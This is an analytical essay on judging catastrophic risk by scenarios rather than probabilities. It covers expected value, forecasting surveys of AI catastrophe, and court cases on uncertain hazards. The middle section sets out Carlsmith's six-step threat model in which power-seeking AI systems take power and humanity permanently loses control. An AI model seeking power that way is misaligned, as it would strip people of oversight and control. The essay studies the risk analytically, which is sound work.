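# Judging catastrophic AI risk by scenarios instead of probabilities

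## What does it mean for a catastrophe claim to resist expected-value calculation?

Scenario judgement is a way of deciding how seriously to take a warning of catastrophe without estimating how probable the catastrophe is. A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from the present to some stated harm. The evaluator judges in words how well the scenario holds together and how far to trust the people who assessed it. Legal scholars, philosophers and risk analysts have worked out versions of this, mostly for dangers nobody has ever seen happen, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet or an AI system that escapes human control. The most developed version is a test for judges proposed by one scholar, Eric E. Johnson of the University of Oklahoma, and is not settled court practice.

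Scenarios offer a way to judge catastrophic risks when the usual method, calculating expected value, fails. To calculate the expected value of a choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results (Beckstead and Thomas 2020, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*). Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. A's expected value is one life and B's is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten lives, so a donor who goes by expected value gives to B, knowing that B will probably save nobody.

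The most familiar reason for choosing by expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for charitable donors, compares a sure gain of 990 with a gamble that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's expected value is 990.01, so someone who could take it millions of times would do slightly better than with the sure gain, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10. A catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once, so the long-run argument is weakest there.

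Still, expected-value calculation explains why unlikely disasters deserve attention. Risk analysts use the term tail risk for outcomes that are improbable but extremely harmful. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying this rule through expected value requires a probability, and for some catastrophe claims no probability is reliable enough to use.

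### When the safety argument may itself be wrong

Suppose a report on some hazardous activity concludes that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this figure is really the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Its authors may have made a mistake. Call this possibility assessment error. Anyone deciding what to do has to allow for it, and the axioms of probability fix how. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given":

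P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), the one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first term is then slightly under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the report's calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

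A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably not too harsh an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. Papers are retracted only when somebody notices a serious flaw, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding and copying errors that would not invalidate a safety argument. These figures don't measure errors in risk assessments directly, and Ord and colleagues know of no reliable statistics that do.

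A flaw can lie in the calculation, in the model it evaluates, or in the background theory behind the model, and any of these can fail while the others are fine. Lord Kelvin used the way the Earth conducts heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. He was badly wrong because nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

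The hardest input to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. With the rest of the example unchanged, lowering this guess to one in a million reduces the total to about two in a billion, while raising it to one in ten increases the total to about one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use, but they think even crude values are enough to show that a stated risk of one in a billion should not be taken at face value. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, goes further and holds that the risk of a mistaken risk assessment is unquantifiable. The two positions are close, because the formula is very good at discrediting a tiny estimate but of little use for producing a better one.

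It can produce a probability bound, which is a ceiling on how likely an event could be. P(X|not A) cannot be more than 1, so P(X) cannot be more than P(X|A) plus P(not A). In the example, the ceiling is about one in 1,000. People easily mistake a ceiling for an estimate. Johnson (2017) explains in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that a bound of one in a billion does not mean the disaster would happen about once in a billion tries; the real risk might be far lower. He thinks it can still be sensible to use the ceiling as a worst case, particularly when the benefits of going ahead are vague. But the choice greatly affects the expected number of deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, a probability of one in 1,000 means eight million expected deaths, while one in a million means 8,000.

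When an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. With ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger. One objection is that this reasoning proves too much, since nobody can be perfectly certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two expected losses cancel. They also apply the argument to their own approach. Even if there is a 90% chance that the approach is mistaken and one should simply believe the report, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

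Assessment error can never be eliminated, but a second, independent safety argument will reduce it. Correcting for this error also matters much less when the stated probability is high. If a good argument puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of error might move the estimate to 10.001%. The correction therefore mostly affects claims that a risk is very small. But the correction to the 10% is small only if the argument behind it is probably sound. If that argument is as likely to be wrong as right, half the estimate depends on how large the risk is if the argument is wrong, and there may be no second argument for estimating that.

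### When nobody agrees on the model

Roulette shows the difference between a known probability and one that depends on a guess. At a well-run American casino, the chance of red is 18 in 38, or about 47%. Rethink Priorities imagines an unfamiliar casino where a gambler thinks there is a 50% chance that the wheel is fair and a 50% chance that it always lands on black. The gambler's probability of red is then half of 47%, or just under 24%. Unlike the 47%, this figure depends on a hunch about whether the casino is honest, and another gambler may have a different hunch.

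In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Measuring a probability normally requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough that their frequency is a guide to the next one. Researchers can create a reference class for a drug's side effects by giving the drug to thousands of people and counting how many have them, but no reference class exists for the destruction of human civilisation. Even humanity's long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since anyone able to consult that record must live on a planet that survived.

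Without a reference class, analysts can try to model how the harm would come about. They use the term "deep uncertainty" when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Estimates can differ enormously even for a machine that already exists and that everyone involved can inspect. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100, a thousand times higher.

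Many risk analysts don't accept that any of this rules out calculation. *Deep Uncertainty*, an overview for risk analysts, reports a widespread view that subjective probability, meaning a number for how strongly a person believes something, is enough, provided the analyst also tests how much the answer depends on that number. Price argues similarly that the probabilities in ordinary risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements, but that there is nothing better to work with when a choice is unavoidable, even if one of the options is to do nothing.

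This is a serious reply, and it is right that a person can always write down some number. But two reasonable people may write down numbers a thousand times apart, and neither may have evidence that would persuade the other. Both can then calculate expected value correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, if a policy costs less than the first person's expected loss but more than the second's. The calculation can't settle their dispute, so they would have to go back to arguing about the scenario.

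### When the stakes swamp everything else

Even if everyone agreed to multiply the stakes by a best-guess probability, the calculation would go wrong when the stakes were large enough. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger approaches the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected value, which he counts in happy days of life with no upper limit. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet in extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this happening at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days, a net gain of 99. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

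Greater scepticism would not have protected Pascal for long, because the mugger can always name a bigger reward. Had Pascal put the probability at one in 10,000 quadrillion instead of one in 10 quadrillion, he would have kept his money until the mugger raised the offer, yet he had no evidence from the alley for choosing one figure over the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in the 2007 post *Pascal’s Mugging*, pointed out that if a reasoner insisted on calculating all such probabilities, tiny differences between them would end up dominating its decision. Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, has since retold the story with research on existential risk in place of the magic.

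Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends a version in which, for any finite benefit one could have for certain and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite benefit that would be better to have at that probability. The equivalent principle for harms is the relevant one for catastrophes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of someone who would choose 1,000 years of suffering for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some vastly longer time. A government that reasoned like this would accept almost any certain loss to slightly reduce the probability of a big enough disaster.

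It is surprisingly hard to say where the theory goes wrong, though most people's first reaction is that this conclusion is absurd. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies. Avoiding this outcome requires either refusing some trade that offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk, or denying that a ticket which beats a second ticket must also beat every ticket the second one beats. Wilkinson adds that the choices of people who reject fanaticism can depend on remote events they cannot affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.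 These problems with the alternatives are the strongest case for sticking with expected value, and they do not rely on the long run.

The opponents have two main options. The first is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, but for catastrophes this has the ugly consequence that once enough people are suffering, any number more makes almost no difference. The second is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) would treat them as zero whatever the stakes. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports his suggested cut-off as one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the cut-off may reasonably differ from person to person.

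Describing an outcome in enough detail makes it improbable enough to fall below a simple cut-off, so whether a risk is ignored depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Cut-offs can also stop people from preventing a disaster they could prevent together. Rethink Priorities retells an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to end all life and a billion people could each, with a moderate sacrifice, reduce the risk by one in a billion. If they all ignore chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts. Rethink Priorities suggests treating known chances differently from guesses. The chance of a fair coin landing tails 100 times in a row is tiny but known exactly, whereas the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is a guess about what the world is like, and the evidence is too coarse to tell one tiny number from another. Rounding down therefore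 makes more sense for the mugger than for the coin, and the small probabilities in catastrophe claims are mostly more like the guess about the mugger.

Kosonen thinks the dispute between fanatics and their critics is unresolved, and it may stay that way for some time. But not every catastrophe claim depends on it. Price argues that the mugging objection has little bearing on AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. A cut-off of one in 2 quadrillion would not exclude any risk that people in that debate worry about, though this doesn't show that the claimed probabilities are credible.

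### The scenario and the people who assess it

Someone who gives up on finding a probability can still examine the scenario and how it was assessed. They can ask whether the scenario needs a mechanism that nobody has observed, how many of its steps have independent support, and whether any step contradicts another. The answers help them judge its plausibility, meaning how well it fits established knowledge and how few unsupported steps it needs. Plausibility in this sense is not a probability, and a plausible scenario can still be very unlikely to happen. They can also ask who carried out the assessment, what those people stood to gain or lose, and whether anyone independent checked it.

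In March 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device, Castle Bravo, that its designers at Los Alamos expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. As Ord and colleagues tell it, the designers understood the theory but had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. They were leading experts who knew what was at stake, and an inquiry into their motives would probably have found nothing wrong. Finding the error required going through the physics and asking what else in the device could react.

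Months before *Challenger* launched, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, foresaw that the seals could fail. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first backed them, then overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. An outsider who knew nothing about rubber could have seen that something was wrong, because people with a schedule to keep had overruled the people who understood the seals.

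Judges are outsiders of this kind, so Johnson wants courts to concentrate on the assessors and their process when no one can settle the science. He acknowledges that a compromised safety assessment is a reason to stop relying on the assessment, but does not show that the activity is dangerous. Someone still has to examine the scenario to establish that.

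## How reliable are the probability estimates for AI catastrophe?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, thinks it is effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future, and "P(doom)" is slang for its probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from the gap between these two estimates. Any one person may be an outlier, so several research groups have collected estimates from many people.

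### Tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants scored well on questions that nobody could check for decades if they correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

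In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants who were best at predicting the others' answers tended to give lower risks. This might be only weak evidence for the lower figures, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

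After months of argument changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked again about the kind of catastrophe covered in the tournament, this time for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, shown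 here below those from 2022.

| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 panel consists of different people, so the table does not show that anyone changed their mind. The experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will progress. Their estimate for 2100 is about the same as that of the 2022 superforecasters if they assume slow progress, and five times as high if they assume rapid progress.

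Other experts have given far higher figures for a much nearer date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could read each other's reasons between rounds. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

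Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so an AI accident that did as much damage would qualify. The 2026 panel's answers also depended on the definition. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A probability of "AI catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without the definition behind it.

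### How the wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023. It covers 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing this, and 10% when it was about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first. A third group answered the first question with a 100-year limit, and its median was also 5%.

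Wording affected the answers about timing even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

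The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel has also had trouble with wording. After readers found an error in how it had asked for predictions on one question, the institute revised the report it had announced in *Introducing LEAP*.

Rewording the extinction question only doubled the median among researchers, but the choice of whom to ask can matter much more. Before a public debate at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 5% question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend a debate about extinction are probably more worried about it than most, and AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. The researchers' survey may have a similar selection problem, since 85% of those contacted did not take part and their views are unknown.

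### Multiplying the steps

Surveys record a number but not how the person arrived at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed his working. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he split one scenario, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070, into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
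2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

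Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If steps three, four and five each have an 80% chance, which is not an outlandish view, the total rises to 25%. Halving Carlsmith's figures for the same three steps gives about 0.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022, a year after he first published the report, he had raised his estimate to over 10%.

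Splitting a scenario into steps can also bias the estimate. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, so multiplying their probabilities gives only a minimum for the probability of AI takeover by any route. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems and said he gave numbers mainly because they made disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk" would.

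Even people who accept the six steps can disagree about how to summarise them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* adapted them for a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, this time assuming that human-level AI gets built. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, but a model that accounted for how widely the answers varied gave a best estimate of 1.6%. For example, if two steps are each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, multiplying their averages gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which also average 25%, even though three of them are below 10%. So a typical figure can be low while the average, which an expected-value calculation would use, stays high. The low figure is a reason to find out which combination is true, but it doesn't show that the average risk is small.

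### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these figures. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

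One way to estimate a probability is induction, which needs a reference class. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is deduction from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur, even though nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

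That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't show that a forecaster's judgement of tail risks is reliable. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in 100, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the average gap between them is around 0.01², or one in 10,000. Each would have to make around 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, before the gap could be distinguished from luck, so someone who constantly exaggerates tiny risks can have an excellent record.

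Overall scores can hide this mistake, but it can be found by testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 1,000 events to which the second forecaster gave 1%, about ten should happen. If none did, the exaggeration would be obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder problem about induction. Nobody has 1,000 events that resemble an AI takeover, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on rare floods may not be on rare technological disasters.

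They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof, they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low. This political view doesn't make low estimates more reliable. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is another judgement about probability and needs the same kind of support.

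Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone in this debate is already estimating probabilities. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, but one that is hard to check. Giving a number makes a forecaster accountable, and changes in the number can be informative even when the number itself is doubtful. Suppose one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person moves to one in 1,000 and the second only to 10.2%, because the second had expected something like this. The different updates show that the two disagreed about the near future, and events can settle that disagreement. On this view, probabilities complement scenario planning because giving them makes people say which events would come before a catastrophe and how much each would worry them.

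Policymakers could have made good use of forecasts on the site Metaculus before Russia invaded Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, its users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023, and by 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, they gave 70%. The invasion settled that question within weeks, but no one will be able to check a forecast about 2100 for a long time.

### Does being right about AI progress help?

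Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the relevant experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across that question and three well-known tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent ones would be, because all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

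More recent forecasts have been closer, though some were still too cautious. Forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

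In the tournament, forecasting experts and AI experts were almost equally accurate overall, and the AI experts did better on questions about AI. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that policymakers, if they must listen to someone, should prefer forecasting experts to AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of existential risk. The short-range results therefore don't show whose long-range views to trust, as defenders of forecasting had hoped they would.

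One reason may be that the groups' scores were too close together to show a pattern. Another may be that short-range questions mostly test the beginning of a scenario like Carlsmith's, where AI becomes powerful, and test little of what happens next. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. Only 23 AI experts answered, and the follow-up defined extinction less precisely. But if these figures are roughly right, agreeing that powerful AI is coming would have reduced the experts' estimate from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

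So the forecasting record gives anyone whose low estimate relied on AI improving slowly a good reason to raise it, and the 2026 panel's answers suggest the increase could be large. But the Olympiad result doesn't show whether an AI system would try to seize power, or whether people would stop it in time. Nobody can build a record of predicting those steps until they have happened, probably more than once.

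### Tiny figures and disputed figures

Physicists who assessed whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth arrived at probabilities so small that the chance of an error in the assessment can be much larger. A few AI estimates have the same weakness. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the chance that they had misunderstood something important was surely greater than that.

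Most estimates of AI catastrophe, which run from well under 1% to tens of per cent, are large enough to avoid this problem. But people disagree about the right model of what would happen, so checking each group's arithmetic would not narrow the gap between the 0.12% and 20% estimates.

Comparing forecasts step by step can sometimes show where forecasters disagree. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps. Their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his original 5%. On the first three steps, they thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, that people would want to build it, and that making it safe would be much harder than making it attractive. They were far less worried about the other three. For example, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster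 would grow into the permanent loss of human control, while they gave 5%. The institute's 2026 panel disagreed over a similar point, with some members expecting early accidents to frighten governments into acting before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

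## What have courts done when asked to stop a possible catastrophe?

When a court is asked for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, judges have to decide on the evidence they have, even if forecasters disagree. If they refuse, the activity can go ahead. Since the 1970s, American and European courts have ruled on asbestos in drinking water, lead in petrol, plutonium on a rocket and a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth. None of them applied the test Johnson proposes, but several had to decide how much support a warning needs when there is no agreed probability.

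### Asbestos in the water, lead in the air

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began processing taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay, Minnesota. It crushed the rock, pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the rest into Lake Superior, about 67,000 tons a day. The federal government sued in 1972, and three states and several environmental groups joined it. This was an ordinary pollution case until June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibres almost identical to asbestos, and that people in Duluth were drinking them and people in Silver Bay were breathing them.

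Workers who inhale asbestos get more cancer than other people, but nobody knew how dangerous it was to swallow small amounts. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that someone who drank Duluth's water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibres as an asbestos worker swallowed in four years. He had assumed twice the concentration that the trial court's own study found. Reserve's expert, using different assumptions, concluded that people would have to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre, many times the measured level, for 60 years before their exposure matched a worker's. Two studies of cancer in Duluth found no increase that anyone could attribute to the plant, but this was weak reassurance because asbestos cancers take years to appear.

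After 139 days of hearings, the trial judge ordered the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, to stop its discharges at once. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the injunction but changed its terms. The judges accepted that harm was not more likely than not, and that they could not forecast any rise in cancer. They considered the probability of harm together with its consequences, without putting a number on either, and found grounds for "a reasonable medical concern". They quoted at length a medical witness, Dr Brown, who said that as a scientist he could not draw a conclusion either way, but as a doctor he thought the fibres should not be in people's drinking water.

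Nobody had shown that the fibres had hurt anyone yet, or that the danger was imminent. The judges still required Reserve to move its dumping onto land or close, but because of this uncertainty they gave it a reasonable time to do so. They told it to start cutting its air emissions immediately. An instant shutdown would have been costly, since the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*.

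Uncertainty mattered more in deciding punishment. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit confirmed that the dumping in the lake had to end on 7 July 1977 unless the two sides settled their dispute over a site on land. It also upheld fines against the company, but only because the waste had discoloured the water. The reasonable medical concern that justified making Reserve stop did not amount to the "material adverse effects" that the company's permit prohibited.

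*Reserve Mining* is only partly an example of judges acting on an unquantified risk. The company was also breaking state and federal pollution rules, and the judges treated those violations as further grounds for an injunction.

The Eighth Circuit drew part of its reasoning about risk from a dissent by Judge J. Skelly Wright. He had dissented in December 1974, when a three-judge panel in Washington struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on lead in petrol. After the Eighth Circuit sided with Wright, all nine judges of his own court, the D.C. Circuit, reheard the lead case. They upheld the limits by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), and Wright wrote the majority opinion.

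The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency and the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air and that about 90% of the lead in the air came from petrol engines. But people also take in lead from food, and some children from old paint, and once lead is in the blood its source makes no difference. Researchers had no unexposed population to use as a comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. Ethyl argued that the agency had to show that harm was at least probable.

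Wright answered that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so both a small chance of a great harm and a large chance of a small harm can endanger people. He even wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this is an expected-value rule, under which a harm ten times as bad justifies regulation at a tenth of the probability. Wright put no numbers into the rule, and he called ranking cancer against lead poisoning "a bizarre exercise in balancing horrors".

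Applied to the end of the world, this rule would justify acting on almost any probability, which would put a court in the same position as Pascal with the mugger. But the D.C. Circuit also required the agency to give rational reasons. The agency could rely on suspected links, trends and projections from imperfect data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

Three of the four dissenters examined one of the agency's arguments step by step. The agency thought that small children were taking in lead from petrol by eating dust. It reasoned that city dust contains a lot of lead, that most of this lead usually comes from exhausts, that children between one and three eat dirt, and that their bodies absorb some of the lead. The dissenters replied that exhaust lead settles in significant amounts only on busy streets, where toddlers do not play, and that the children who do play there are mostly too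 old to eat dirt.

This objection is a practical example of judging by scenario, because it needs no probabilities and anyone can follow it. But it relies on the judges' own belief about where the dust settles. The agency reported that most of the commenting scientists without ties to industry or environmental groups thought dust was an important source. The court's majority did not decide the point, because it found the agency's other evidence sufficient.

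### Plutonium on a rocket

In October 1997 NASA was about to launch Cassini, a probe bound for Saturn that carried 72.3 pounds of plutonium for power. Two groups, one in Hawaii and one in Florida, asked a federal court to stop the launch. They feared that an accident would scatter the plutonium, either because the rocket failed at launch or because the probe fell into the atmosphere when it swung past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed.

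In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did have numerical estimates of the risk. Judge David Ezra cited NASA's figures for the Cassini mission, which put the chance of cancer deaths at one in 100,000 from an accident on the launch pad and one in a million from an accidental re-entry. The plaintiffs replied that NASA had grossly underestimated the risk to *Challenger*, so its figures for Cassini were guesswork too.

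This was a reasonable argument that NASA's assessment could be wrong. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the analysis would have put the upper bound on the risk far above either of NASA's figures. But Ezra regarded the plaintiffs' case as conjecture. Much of their evidence was about earlier missions or plutonium in general, and very little concerned how NASA had reached its decision on Cassini.

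The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their major projects. A judge decides only whether the agency took a "hard look" at those effects, not whether its figures are right. Ezra found that NASA had met this standard. It had published two long statements, considered possible accidents, and rejected solar power because sunlight at Saturn is only 1% as strong as on Earth.

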